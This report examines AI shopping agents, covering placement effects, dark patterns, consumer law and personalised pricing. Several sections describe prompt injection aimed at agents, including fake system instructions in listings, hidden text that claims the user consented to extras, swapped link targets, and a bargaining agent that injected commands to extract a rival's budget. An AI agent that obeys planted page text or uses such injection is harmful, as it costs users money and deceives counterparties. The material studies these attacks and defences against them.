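A shop can influence what an agent buys without tricking it. *CAVEAT* reports an experiment that moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results and changed nothing else about it. Before the move, the agent opened the product's page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterwards, it opened the page in every run and bought the product in 48. Better visibility can't fully explain the change, because the agent had usually looked at the product before the move. The placement seems to have made the product look like a better choice.

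*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) studied such influences in a mock online shop, where the researchers randomly varied the listings to separate the effect of a product's position or badge from the product's own merits. According to the summary in *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026), agents respond systematically to price, ratings, reviews, position and the platform's endorsements, but different models make quite different choices. If Ana switched to an agent built on another model, she might get different headphones from the same page.

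Some of these responses are sensible, since a high rating and a low price are both reasons to buy. A listing's position is a much weaker reason, especially if the seller paid for it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* also expects sellers to use AI to rewrite their listings around what shopping agents respond to. For example, if agents favor headphone listings that mention battery life first, a seller could put it first in an accurate description. This wouldn't deceive anyone, but it could still take sales from better headphones with a less carefully written page.

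The user's own wording can have a similar effect. Li and colleagues asked an agent for a laptop that was light and had a long battery life, giving the two preferences equal weight. Across the product types they tested this way, the agent mostly bought the product that was best on the preference mentioned first, among those it had inspected.

#### The first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Bansal, Hua and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, describes experiments in a simulated market. AI agents for up to 100 customers searched for restaurants or contractors, asked questions and paid, while other agents answered for up to 300 businesses. Every model tended to accept the first proposal it received. According to the paper, this gave response speed an advantage of 10 to 30 times over quality. If Ana's agent worked this way, sellers would gain more from answering quickly than from offering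 her better headphones.

Showing agents more businesses didn't help customers either. The study measured how well customers did by the value of getting what they had asked for, minus the price. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, this measure fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. These were 2025 models, but the CAVEAT runs that ended on page one suggest that agents still do this.

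### Instructions hidden in a page

A seller can also try to give the agent orders by writing them on the page, which is called prompt injection. Anyone who can write on the page can try this, because a browser agent, like Claudius with the fake board notes, can't reliably tell who wrote the text it receives. They might, for instance, add a sentence claiming that the user has already agreed to the premium version.

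The text may be invisible to people, because it matches the background or sits in code that the browser doesn't display. An agent that uses only screenshots would miss hidden text, but it can still read a planted sentence in plain view. Someone other than the seller can also plant text. *SovereignPA-Bench* cites research on instructions planted in product reviews, which any customer can write.

Bansal and colleagues tested an attack in their market in which a restaurant's description contained a fake system instruction to choose that restaurant. A stronger version added false emergency warnings about its competitors. The team also tried more traditional lies, including invented awards, made-up reviews and scare stories about food poisoning, and they report weaknesses across the models they tested.

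Hidden instructions are harder for a shopper to notice and complain about than dark patterns. Ana could go back to the shop and take a picture of the ticked warranty box, but she would probably never find a hidden sentence, and she might see nothing wrong with the page.

An attacker can also redirect an agent without giving it an instruction. Shi, Fang and Chen changed the destination of the link an agent was about to click. The new address didn't show in the screenshot but appeared in the accessibility tree, which the agents also received. When given the brief warning, all five models followed the altered link every time.

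It is unclear how often any of this happens in real shops. Ersoy and colleagues wrote that prompt injection had barely been documented outside the laboratory, while dark patterns were everywhere. An anonymous marketplace seller has less to lose than an established shop, which risks its reputation if someone finds a hidden instruction in its code.

### Do warnings help?

The easiest defence is to tell the agent to be careful, and it helps a little. Ersoy and colleagues added three kinds of warning to the user's request in two test situations. General advice to watch for deceptive design helped least. The most specific warnings named the trick and explained how to avoid it, for example by removing the warranty before checkout. These cut susceptibility by about 32%, but agents still fell for the tricks 43% of the time. To give such a warning, Ana would have had to know about the warranty before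 her agent reached the shop.

Cuvin and colleagues gave agents definitions and examples of dark patterns, which reduced the tricks' success by 12% on average. A second model that inspected each page and pointed out suspected tricks reduced it by 29%. Recognising a trick isn't always enough, though. One agent answering a confusing question about data sharing correctly worked out that "oppose not allowing" meant "allow", then chose the answer that shared the data.

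Detailed rules had a larger effect on the newer models in the tests by Shi and colleagues. The rules required the agent to check that the cart contained only what the user had asked for and that the total matched the items. With them, agents went ahead with an unwanted extra in 11% to 27% of runs, down from 100%. The rules helped much less with the inflated total, which agents still accepted in 75% to 100% of runs. GPT-5.1 missed every 20% overcharge but did better when the shop added 50% or doubled the price.

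These rules also stopped many purchases. Of the tasks that involved an added item, GPT-5.1 completed 53% under the brief warning but only 9% under the detailed rules. Sometimes it removed the item and carried on, which is what most users would want. The test's instructions didn't let it ask the user, so a refusal to buy counted as a failed task. In real use, stopping to tell Ana about a $29 extra would be reasonable.

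Changing how the agent works seems more promising than giving it advice. Li and colleagues had the model turn the user's request into a fixed list of requirements before it started browsing. They also gave it a tool for checking, before it bought anything, whether the search was wide enough and whether any missing fact could change the choice. In the store with 2,112 products, these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of correct purchases from zero to 80%. With similar guidance written into the prompt instead, the share was only 13%.

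In the smaller store, which used a cheaper version of GPT-5.6, the added structure made shopping take 2.6 times as long. The structure also needs a capable model, since a small open model reached only 4% with the same help. But comparing a total with the sum of the items is simple arithmetic, so a supplier could use ordinary code for it.

### From test sites to real shops

These figures don't show the chance that an agent will waste its user's money on a given purchase, because the researchers made sure that agents would meet a trick, and some real orders involve none. *CAVEAT* also has the shop always promote the wrong products, while a real shop will sometimes promote one that suits the buyer.

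Other features of the tests make them too easy on agents. Li and colleagues left out fake reviews, false discounts and items added to the cart without the agent's action, and some real shops use all three. Test shops also stay the same from one run to the next, whereas a real seller can try several pages and keep the one that sells the most warranties. If many visitors are agents, that page may be one that works on agents, even if the seller never meant to deceive them.

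The tested agents also differ from commercial ones. Many were research set-ups that finished the task without a user, whereas Muse and ChatGPT Wallet stop for approval before payment. This gives the user a chance to catch an unwanted extra that the agent missed. Approval helps much less when the agent overlooks a better product on page 12 of the results, because the user never sees that product.

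#### What would be a fair comparison?

Reviewers criticised the Purdue study for having no human baseline. Ersoy and colleagues replied that a proper baseline would need participants balanced by age, education, employment and internet use, and a design that didn't make them suspicious. The SusBench participants had a median age of 25, and all shopped online at least weekly. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which older and less educated people were more susceptible to some dark patterns. An agent that only matches the SusBench participants might therefore still avoid some dark patterns better than older or less educated users would on their own.

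Tests should expose people and agents to the same tricks, which should not have been tuned on only one of the groups. The people should shop with their own money, on their usual phones, and at their usual time, even if that is the end of a working day. Results should also separate four outcomes, depending on whether the buyer got the right product and whether the trick worked. Otherwise, an agent that never reaches the checkout appears to have resisted the trick. It would also help to add up the money lost, since most of these tests count accepting a cookie banner and starting a $144-a-year subscription as one failure each.

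The comparison should include people who supervise an agent, because the main products work that way today. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested six agents on 16 dark patterns and also looked at human oversight.

A study comparing agents with people should also run for months, because some SusBench participants said they had learned over the years to spot pre-ticked boxes and close pop-ups. An agent may repeat the same mistake until its supplier changes something, and a page that fools one copy of a popular agent can fool the copies other customers use. But the supplier can fix every copy with one update.

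## Does the law against dark patterns cover tricks aimed at software?

The law mostly covers tricks that could also have fooled a person. Ana's warranty and free trial were on a page that any visitor might have seen, and most of the rules apply to the page or the seller's conduct, so her use of an agent changes little. It is much less certain that the law covers text a seller writes that only software can read, because several of the main tests depend on what would mislead a consumer, and no consumer saw that text.

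### What the main rules test

All of these rules predate the first shopping agents on general sale.

| Rule | What makes a practice unlawful | Does it need a misled person? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the US FTC Act, deception | It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, on a point that matters to their choice | Yes, but a hypothetical one |
| Section 5, unfairness | It causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh | No |
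| US Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) | The seller of a renewing subscription takes billing details before clearly disclosing the main terms, charges without "express informed consent", or offers no simple way to stop the charges | No, but consent has to be informed |
| California's privacy law | An interface has "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice" | Probably |
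| Article 25 of the EU Digital Services Act | An online platform's interface deceives or manipulates its users, or otherwise materially distorts their ability to make free and informed decisions | Perhaps not |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | It is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that she would not otherwise have taken | Yes, but a hypothetical one, unless the practice is on a blacklist |
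| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Much the same test as the directive, with its own blacklist and a duty to state key facts such as the total price | Yes, but a hypothetical one, except under the blacklist and that duty |

These tests depend on how a page would affect a hypothetical consumer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to show that the page fooled an actual shopper. European judges imagine someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, and in *Compass Banca* (2024) the EU Court of Justice accepted that this person may have cognitive biases. A seller that shows everyone the same page therefore gains little by pointing out that the visitor that kept the warranty was a program.

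Two of the rules would give Ana little help. California's definition concerns consent to the use of personal data, so it would matter if the shop had steered her agent into accepting tracking. Article 25 applies only to online platforms, such as marketplaces that host other sellers, and it excludes practices that the directive already covers.

### The warranty

In the EU, the warranty is the easiest part of Ana's complaint. Under Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive, a seller needs the buyer's express consent to any payment on top of the main price. If the seller infers consent from a default the buyer had to reject, such as a pre-ticked box, Ana can claim the money back. The rule doesn't depend on whether the box fooled anyone, so it works just as well when the visitor is a program. It would help her less if the agent had ticked an empty box itself, because the seller could then say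 it had asked for consent.

UK regulations contain the same rule. In *Direct consumer enforcement*, Cochrane (2026), the CMA's head of consumer protection, tells businesses to show the total price throughout and not to preselect extra services. The CMA can fine companies directly for unfair practices, and its fines between April and October 2026 totalled more than £11.8 million.

The United States has no general ban on preselected extras, so the FTC would have to rely on section 5 of the FTC Act. Whether the preselected warranty was deceptive would depend on how the page presented it. If the checkout clearly listed the warranty at $29, a reasonable shopper might well have noticed it.

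An unfairness claim may suit Ana better. In 2016 a federal court in Seattle held Amazon liable for billing parents for their children's in-app purchases. The parents often never saw the purchase screens. Amazon was liable because the account holders had not given informed consent to the charges and could not reasonably have avoided them.

Like the parents, Ana paid for something she didn't click on. But they had given a child a tablet to play with, whereas she gave her agent a card and told it to shop. The seller would argue that she could have used an agent that asks before paying. That argument is fair for agents in general, but weaker for a warranty she had no reason to expect.

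### The free trial

ROSCA is the main federal law covering the trial offer. If the shop explained the $12 renewal only after taking the card details, it broke the statute, whether Ana or her agent signed up. It is harder to say whether Ana gave the consent that the statute also requires. The shop would rely on the rules on attribution and imputed knowledge to argue that her agent knew the terms and accepted them for her. The FTC would answer that the statute requires the *consumer's* consent, and that "express informed consent" means little if a consumer can give it without knowing that the subscription exists.

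The FTC's reading seems closer to the statute's purpose, and it doesn't have to make agent purchases unworkable. ROSCA requires consent before the seller charges the card, so during a free trial the seller has days or weeks to write to Ana and ask whether she wants to pay.

California has a separate law on automatic renewals, which requires affirmative consent to the renewal terms and, for free trials longer than 31 days, a reminder before the trial ends. In the UK, new subscription rules under the 2024 Act start in January 2027, according to Cochrane. They will require sellers to send reminders before a trial turns into a paid contract. A reminder could reach Ana even if her agent saw every earlier screen, as long as the agent doesn't also handle her email.

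### Text that only software can read

Suppose the shop leaves the warranty box unticked but hides a sentence in the page's code stating that the customer has already agreed to the warranty. The agent reads the sentence and ticks the box. A person who opens the same page doesn't see the sentence, so the form looks honest.

Under the EU directive, a practice is misleading if it contains false information and is likely to make the average consumer take a decision she would not otherwise have taken. The sentence is false, so it meets the first condition. On the second, the seller could argue that Ana decided nothing, because she never saw the page. But the seller would also be claiming that the agent's click was Ana's own act and that she must pay. If the click counts as her decision for the contract, a court has good reason to count it as her decision under the directive too. No court is known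 to have ruled on this.

The directive also lets a court narrow the average consumer to the group that a practice targets. If that group is people who shop through agents, a court could ask how their software would typically react. Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law* asks whether tests designed around human behaviour would remain appropriate if both sides used agents. In contrast, *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), sees no need to fundamentally revise the average-consumer standard. Defining the group is probably easier than working out what a typical agent would do, because agents differ widely in how easily they are tricked.

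A hidden command is harder to fit into these rules than a hidden lie. "Choose this product and ignore the others" is neither true nor false. It is not obviously an aggressive practice either, since European and UK law define those by harassment, coercion or undue influence. That leaves the directive's general clause against practices that fall short of professional diligence and distort consumers' behaviour. A court would surely find that hiding commands in a web page falls short of professional diligence, but it would also have to find that the command distorted a consumer's behaviour.

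If the directive doesn't cover the trick, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act might, because it excludes only practices that the directive covers. The Act defines an interface as any software, including part of a website, so page code should count. Article 25's wording on distorted decisions doesn't expressly require users to see what distorts them. But the article applies only to platforms, so it wouldn't cover a trick on an independent headphone shop's own site.

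American unfairness law handles the hidden sentence better than any of these. The sentence costs many people money, they can't avoid it because they can't see it, and it has no benefit to weigh against the harm. The FTC would need to show that the total injury was substantial, but a small loss to a large number of people can be enough.

Banning all text that people can't see would go too far. Shops write image descriptions for blind customers' screen readers and page summaries for search engines, and both usually stay off the screen. A hidden sentence that accurately describes the battery life may influence an agent, but would be hard to call fraud. Busch also describes changes to a product photograph that are too small for people to notice but alter what an agent takes the object to be. A rule would need to depend on whether the material is false or is designed to override the user's instructions,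 and even this wording might not cover the altered photograph.

### Does consumer law assume a deliberating person?

In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue that the problem goes well beyond hidden text, because the whole system assumes a human shopper. False advertising law protects people from deceptive claims, disclosure rules give them facts, and trademarks help them recognise who made a product. All three rely on the premise that somewhere in the transaction "a person is deliberating", which may no longer be true if an agent does the shopping.

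Bartholomew and Becher also think that shopping has value in itself. People form tastes and express political values by shopping, and they show care by choosing gifts. An agent trained on past purchases could keep those tastes from changing. Bartholomew and Becher propose audited labels showing how an agent weighs its recommendations, a right to move preferences to a competing agent, and an "off button" for purchases that carry personal meaning. They want any such law to expire unless legislators renew it.

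The CMA writes in *Agentic AI and consumers* that recent enforcement depends more on how a practice affects consumers' decisions than on whether the technology is new. It has already acted against false urgency claims built into web pages, so UK law covers design as well as wording.

This is at most a partial answer to Bartholomew and Becher. The CMA's formula still refers to decision-making, which they say may disappear. The CMA's example is an AI agent that steers or misleads consumers, and its guidance is for businesses that deploy agents. Neither deals with a shop that misleads the customer's own agent. The formula would settle the matter if Ana's $29 loss were the effect that counts, but not if someone must first show that the trick influenced her thinking.

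Bartholomew and Becher overstate the problem for rules about what a seller does. The ban on pre-ticked boxes, ROSCA's rule on the order of disclosure and the American unfairness test don't depend on anyone deliberating. Their argument is much stronger for disclosure, because a warning in large type can satisfy every rule on prominence without reaching the person who pays.

In the Centre on Regulation in Europe's July 2026 paper on agentic AI, Busch similarly finds that EU consumer law is "human-centric" and that no provision protects agents from manipulation the way the dark-pattern rules protect people. Busch counts this among the most urgent gaps, along with the validity of contracts that agents make and the acknowledgement of a duty to pay. Some of the centre's members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or gave input to the paper's series but are not responsible for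 its contents.

Busch considers it plausible but unproven that agents protect people from ordinary dark patterns, and the tests support his caution. He expects bad actors to move towards "agentic dark patterns" such as planted instructions.

Busch mostly proposes adjusting existing law. He argues that unfair-practice rules should cover manipulation of agents as well as people, and that the protocols agents use should include consumer duties as mandatory fields. Agents that buy without asking should face stricter design rules than those that ask, possibly including human confirmation of each purchase above a certain price. He also thinks lawmakers are now more likely to act too late than too early. Legal uncertainty could keep cautious suppliers out of Europe, while others launch anyway and leave their customers with less protection than ordinary shoppers.

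### What the Amazon Prime case rested on

Enforcing even a rule that clearly covers software takes evidence. In its largest case about enrolment tricks, the FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that it had signed up millions of people for Prime, its paid membership, without their informed consent and had made cancelling needlessly hard. Amazon settled in September 2025, days into the trial, agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds without admitting wrongdoing.

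Some of the evidence against Amazon was the order of its screens. Before the trial, the judge ruled that the company had broken ROSCA by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. The FTC also had internal messages, including one in which an employee called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". Members' behaviour was evidence too, because someone who pays for a service and hardly uses it probably didn't mean to buy it. Under the settlement, automatic refunds went to people who had joined through the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in a year.

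If agents did the clicking, the order of the screens would still be useful evidence, but screenshots would no longer be enough. An investigator would need the code that the shop sent to agents, since a site can show different visitors different pages. The seller's internal messages could be as damaging as before. For example, a company that tested which hidden wording sold the most warranties to agents would probably have a record of the results.

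The agent's log would partly replace the customer's account of what she saw, since it could show whether the hidden sentence entered the prompt and what the agent did next. But the agent's supplier holds the log and may not want to reveal how easily a shop fooled its product.

Investigators could run the same agent on the page hundreds of times, with and without the disputed text, and count how many warranties it buys. They could never test a human shopper this way, because a person remembers the first visit. The test only works if the model is still available. The Amazon case took more than two years to reach trial, and by then a supplier might have replaced the agent several times.

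Complaints would be weaker evidence, because Ana can't report a sentence she never saw. Non-use would still be good evidence for a service like her trial, because it suggests the service was unwanted whether a person or an agent signed up. It would be less reliable for something like Prime, since an agent might choose the free delivery every time and make it look as if the customer wanted the membership.

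### Where new rules stand in December 2026

The FTC tried to tighten American subscription rules with its 2024 "click-to-cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the commission had skipped a required economic analysis. The FTC later invited comments on a petition to revive the rule, but no replacement appears to be in force. That leaves ROSCA, section 5 and state laws such as California's. Neither ROSCA nor California's renewal law mentions AI agents, so a court will have to decide what "express informed consent" means when software gives it.

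A proposed EU regulation does mention tricks aimed at software, but it isn't law yet. The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November 2026 to replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after entry into force, and would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest, according to the timetable cited in *Digitalregeln* (2026), by Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues.

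Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid any trader to run an interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this closes the gap in Article 25 of the Digital Services Act by covering ordinary shops as well as platforms. The Commission itself could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain widespread infringements.

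The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act would add ten dark patterns to the list of practices that are always unfair, including creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Deceptive design was often illegal already, but it spread because authorities had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a digital rights adviser, in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. A blacklist reduces how much they have to prove. The adviser also objects that other parts of the proposal still leave people to protect themselves by changing settings.

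Article 10 still refers to *consumers*, so the hidden sentence raises the same difficulty. The Commission could later add patterns to the blacklist without a new act of Parliament, and text aimed at agents would be an obvious candidate. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough where AI agents are involved.

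Articles 26 and 27 do deal with agents, but they take a different approach. Article 26 regulates the companies that offer agents to consumers. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a consumer would have to choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria she sets, or none. She could change this choice at any time. Before asking for confirmation, the agent must give her the key facts, and the recitals state that using an agent waives none of her rights. Article 27 would ease information duties where both sides are automated.

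If Ana had asked to confirm anything above $200, an agent that followed her rule would have stopped at $218 to ask her. Article 26 excludes financial services, so it might not cover the warranty if it were sold as insurance.

Her trial falls under Article 20. *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the seller would have to remind her before the trial became paid and obtain her active acceptance. In *Digitalregeln*, Busch praises this rule but regrets that it covers only free trials. A seller could avoid it by charging a small fee first, as JustAnswer did.

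Agents could create another gap. If Ana had let her agent handle her email and act without her confirmation, the reminder might go to the agent. Unless the final text requires a person to accept, the agent that started the trial might also agree to pay for it.

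## Can sellers charge more because an agent is buying?

Sellers can charge more when an agent is buying. Few laws stop them, though some require a notice. Charging more is easier if the agent reveals how much its user would spend, and harder if it compares shops and reveals little. The best evidence so far comes from simulated bargaining, in which some agents disclosed their budgets and then paid more than the list price.

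### What a personalised price needs

Personalised pricing means using data about a buyer to set that buyer's price. Critics usually call it surveillance pricing. It differs from dynamic pricing, in which the price changes with demand or stock, usually for everyone at once.

The seller needs to estimate the buyer's willingness to pay, which is the most she would give for the product at that moment. *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues, 2026) points out that this differs from what she can afford, because people pay more for something they urgently need. The paper, from two American campaign groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Consumer Federation of America, describes sellers combining their own records, such as past purchases and gestures in an app, with profiles from data brokers. The seller can then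 change the price, show the buyer more expensive products, or raise the list price for everyone and vary the discounts.

Charging more fails if the buyer can easily find a lower price elsewhere. Suppose the headphones cost Ana's seller $130 a pair. The seller earns $35 if it charges her $165, the price other people pay, and $59 if it charges her $189. If she would certainly buy at $165, the higher quote earns more on average as long as the risk of losing her is below about 41%.

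Knowing her $200 limit helps the seller judge that risk. The seller can be confident that she can afford $189, so the main danger is that her agent will look elsewhere. If the agent doesn't, she loses $24.

The agent may reveal the buyer's spending limit without being asked. If it searches a shop with the price filter set to $200 or less, the shop receives that number.

### Will agents defeat personalised prices or help them?

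The law professors Michal Gal and Niva Elkin-Koren argued in *Algorithmic Consumers* (2017), several years before language models could shop, that buying through software could help people avoid higher prices. Software can check many sellers with little effort and hide the buyer's identity from them. It could also pool many users' orders so that the seller can't tell what each user would pay.

The Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* (October 2026) calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing" because they get more data, trust and access than earlier software. Hedges (2026) testified to the US Senate that online platforms already use customer profiles to decide what to show people and how much to charge, and that shopping agents are part of the same system.

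Each prediction could be right about a different kind of agent. An agent that visits five shops without logging in gives each shop little information about the buyer. An agent that uses Ana's existing accounts links the visit to her purchase history. If it also reads her email, it may know that her old headphones broke the day before a long flight, and a seller would want to know that she needs a new pair urgently.

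Gal and Elkin-Koren's argument also depends on agents comparing sellers. In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built, every model tended to accept the first proposal it received. If a shop can recognise an agent that rarely compares offers, it can charge that agent's users more without knowing anything about them as individuals. It might likewise offer its lowest price to an agent known to check ten competitors.

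### Personalised prices in practice

For its study of surveillance pricing, the Federal Trade Commission used its investigatory powers in 2024 to obtain client lists from companies that sell pricing tools. According to Geoghegan and colleagues, the lists covered 250 businesses across a broad range of consumer industries. Many of these tools also set prices from stock levels, demand and competitors' prices, so not all 250 businesses necessarily charged each customer a different price.

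A 2014 study with 300 participants found that nine of 16 travel and retail websites showed customers different prices or steered some of them to more expensive options. In 2025, the news site SFGate found hotel sites showing higher prices to people searching from the San Francisco area, in one case $500 more than to someone in Phoenix.

An investigation found that prices in Target's app jumped when a customer entered the store's premises. Geoghegan and colleagues presume that Target expected people already at the store to be less likely to shop around. Sellers have the same reason to charge more when a buyer's agent never checks other shops.

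In the best-known test of grocery delivery prices, Consumer Reports and the think tank Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers check the prices of the same groceries on Instacart, and found differences of up to 23% for a single item. Instacart ended its price experiments after the findings came out, and denied that they were surveillance pricing. It may have been right, because a company can assign prices at random to study how customers react without using any data about them, though customers who get the higher price still pay more.

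Geoghegan and colleagues tried to collect every publicly reported example of surveillance pricing, and none of them involves a shopping agent. This doesn't rule out surveillance pricing aimed at agents, since they found cases hard to detect even when people did the shopping.

Testing this directly would be fairly simple. Researchers could send an agent and a person to the same product page at the same moment, from the same place and with no stored history. They could also send two identical agents, only one of which reveals a $200 budget. They would need to repeat each comparison many times, because a shop that experiments with its prices could show the two visitors different prices by chance.

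### When agents bargain with agents

Haggling gives a seller more chances to use what a buyer's agent reveals, because each offer can respond to the agent's last message. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and homes between pairs of AI agents. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost. The buyer's agent had a budget and instructions to get the lowest possible price and not to reveal the budget unless necessary.

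#### Leaked budgets

The researchers tried five budgets for each product. The highest was 20% above the retail price. Ana's $200 limit is similar, at 21% above the $165 that others paid.

With budgets that high, some agents paid more than the list price. Often, the seller's agent asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and the buyer's agent told it. The seller's agent then quoted a price near that figure, and the buyer's agent accepted. DeepSeek's models and three newer OpenAI models avoided overpaying, but the other four models overpaid at least occasionally.

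Agents with larger budgets also got smaller discounts. The average discount varied by almost nine percentage points between budget levels, and agents with plenty of money tended to accept the first price below their limit. Some of this difference arises because an agent with less than the retail price can only buy at a discount. But a model might also naturally treat any price within "at most $200" as a good one, and Ana's agent may have done so.

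An agent supplier can prevent this kind of leak by keeping the limit out of the language model's prompt. Ordinary code can store the $200 limit and block any order above it, while the model bargains using another figure, such as the lowest price it has found elsewhere.

But if Ana hides her limit from the seller, she has a weaker legal case against an overspend. AP2 partly avoids this conflict by enforcing the limit at payment, where the seller doesn't need to see it.

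#### Agents that overspend

Some agents exceeded their budgets, at rates ranging from 0.4% of cases for GPT-4o-mini to almost 12% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent with a $500 budget that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone that normally cost $1,000.

Agents went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price, so the risk was greatest for people who could least afford to overspend. OpenAI's o3 was the best negotiator overall, but it went over budget in 2.7% of cases, several times as often as GPT-4o-mini.

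#### Strong and weak models

Zhu and colleagues measured what a weaker model costs its user by comparing deals that every pairing of models had completed. When the seller used DeepSeek-R1, buyers with a weaker agent paid 1% to 2% more than buyers who also used DeepSeek-R1. On Ana's $189 headphones, 2% is less than $4. But homes dominated this comparison, in which the average price was above $1.4 million, so even that figure is uncertain for headphones.

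A better model helped sellers much more than buyers. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points depending on the seller's agent when GPT-3.5 was buying, but by 2.6 points between the best and worst buyer's agents when GPT-3.5 was selling. If this held in real shops, Ana would gain little by paying for a better agent, while the shop could gain a lot. But in Anthropic's Project Deal, the stronger model was worth about as much to buyers as to sellers.

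All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may leak and overspend less. The researchers also chose not to tune the instructions, while a company selling a shopping agent presumably would.

A shop could bargain using a statistical program instead of a language model. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people, several language models and some purpose-built statistical programs played the same trading games. The statistical programs gained the most, by making aggressive offers that the other side often rejected. People and language models did about equally well. Aggressive offers suit a retailer with thousands of customers better than they suit Ana, who wants only one pair of headphones, because the retailer can lose many sales and still gain overall.

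#### What instructions can do

Good instructions can give one side an advantage even when both use the same model. MIT researchers ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then bargained with each other over purchases, leases and jobs. The published study covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly the first 120,000, in which every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini.

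The agent that captured the most value for its own side used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. Whenever the other agent offered less than the position it had revealed, the attacking agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" The person who wrote the attacking agent's instructions reported working for a company that supplies AI negotiation to large corporations, so businesses may well have access to the technique.

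The targeted agents rated the experience among the worst 4% in the competition, which lowered the attacker's overall ranking. But a seller that doesn't expect the customer to return wouldn't care about poor ratings from software.

An agent can also protect its user's budget without being hostile, and it can decline to reveal that budget without lying about it. The overall winner planned its position step by step before negotiating and had safeguards against revealing the plan to the other side. It reached a deal 81% of the time and still captured more value than about 93% of its rivals.

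Friendly agents reached agreement more often but got less from their deals, while agents told to be dominant got more. A buyer like Ana should probably care more about the price than about reaching a deal, because many other shops sell headphones. Friendliness would be more useful to someone negotiating a lease on the only flat near her work.

Vaccaro sees two possible effects on inequality, according to 凤凰网. Capable agents could give professional bargaining skills to people who have no time to learn them and can't hire a negotiator. But if the people with the most resources also use the best agents, the technology could reinforce their existing advantages. Zhu and colleagues worry particularly about shoppers who run a small model on their phone and negotiate against a merchant's much larger one in the cloud.

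### The law in December 2026

No general rule in the United States, the EU or the UK bans personalised prices. The older rules require a notice, and several American states and cities have recently gone further. The table draws on Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) and Smalley's *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (2026).

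| Place | Main rule | Start | Would it cover Ana's headphones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Sellers must disclose automated personalised prices | May 2022 | Yes |
| New York State | Sellers must display a fixed notice | November 2025 | Yes |
| Maryland | Large food shops and delivery services may not use a shopper's data to charge her more for food | October 2026 | No |
| Connecticut | Retailers may not personalise prices, with exceptions | July 2027 | Yes |
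| New Jersey | Nobody may personalise the price of groceries and household goods | August 2027 | No |
| New York City | Businesses may not personalise prices, except for genuine discounts | Council approved it in November 2026 | Yes |

The Future of Privacy Forum gives February 2027 as Connecticut's start date, but Greenberg Traurig cites a later act that moved it to July. Seattle passed a ban in October 2026.

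#### Europe

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a seller that personalised a price through automated decision-making must tell the consumer before they enter the contract. It doesn't have to say what data it used or what other people pay. The UK has no equivalent duty, although hiding a personalised price could still be an unfair commercial practice.

Data protection law adds some restrictions in both the EU and the UK. A shop that uses Ana's personal data to set her price needs a legal basis and has to tell her that it does this. Her $200 limit becomes personal data once the shop can link it to her. She could also argue that her agent provided the limit so that the shop could find suitable headphones, and that using it to raise the price is incompatible with that purpose.

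EU law also restricts fully automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An extra $24 for headphones is unlikely to have such an effect, though a much higher price for something essential might.

#### The United States

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires sellers to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" when an algorithm sets a price using the consumer's personal data. The state can seek penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, and the law has survived a free-speech challenge from the National Retail Federation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act* (2026). In June the state legislature passed a bill that would replace the notice with a ban, but the governor hadn't signed it by early September.

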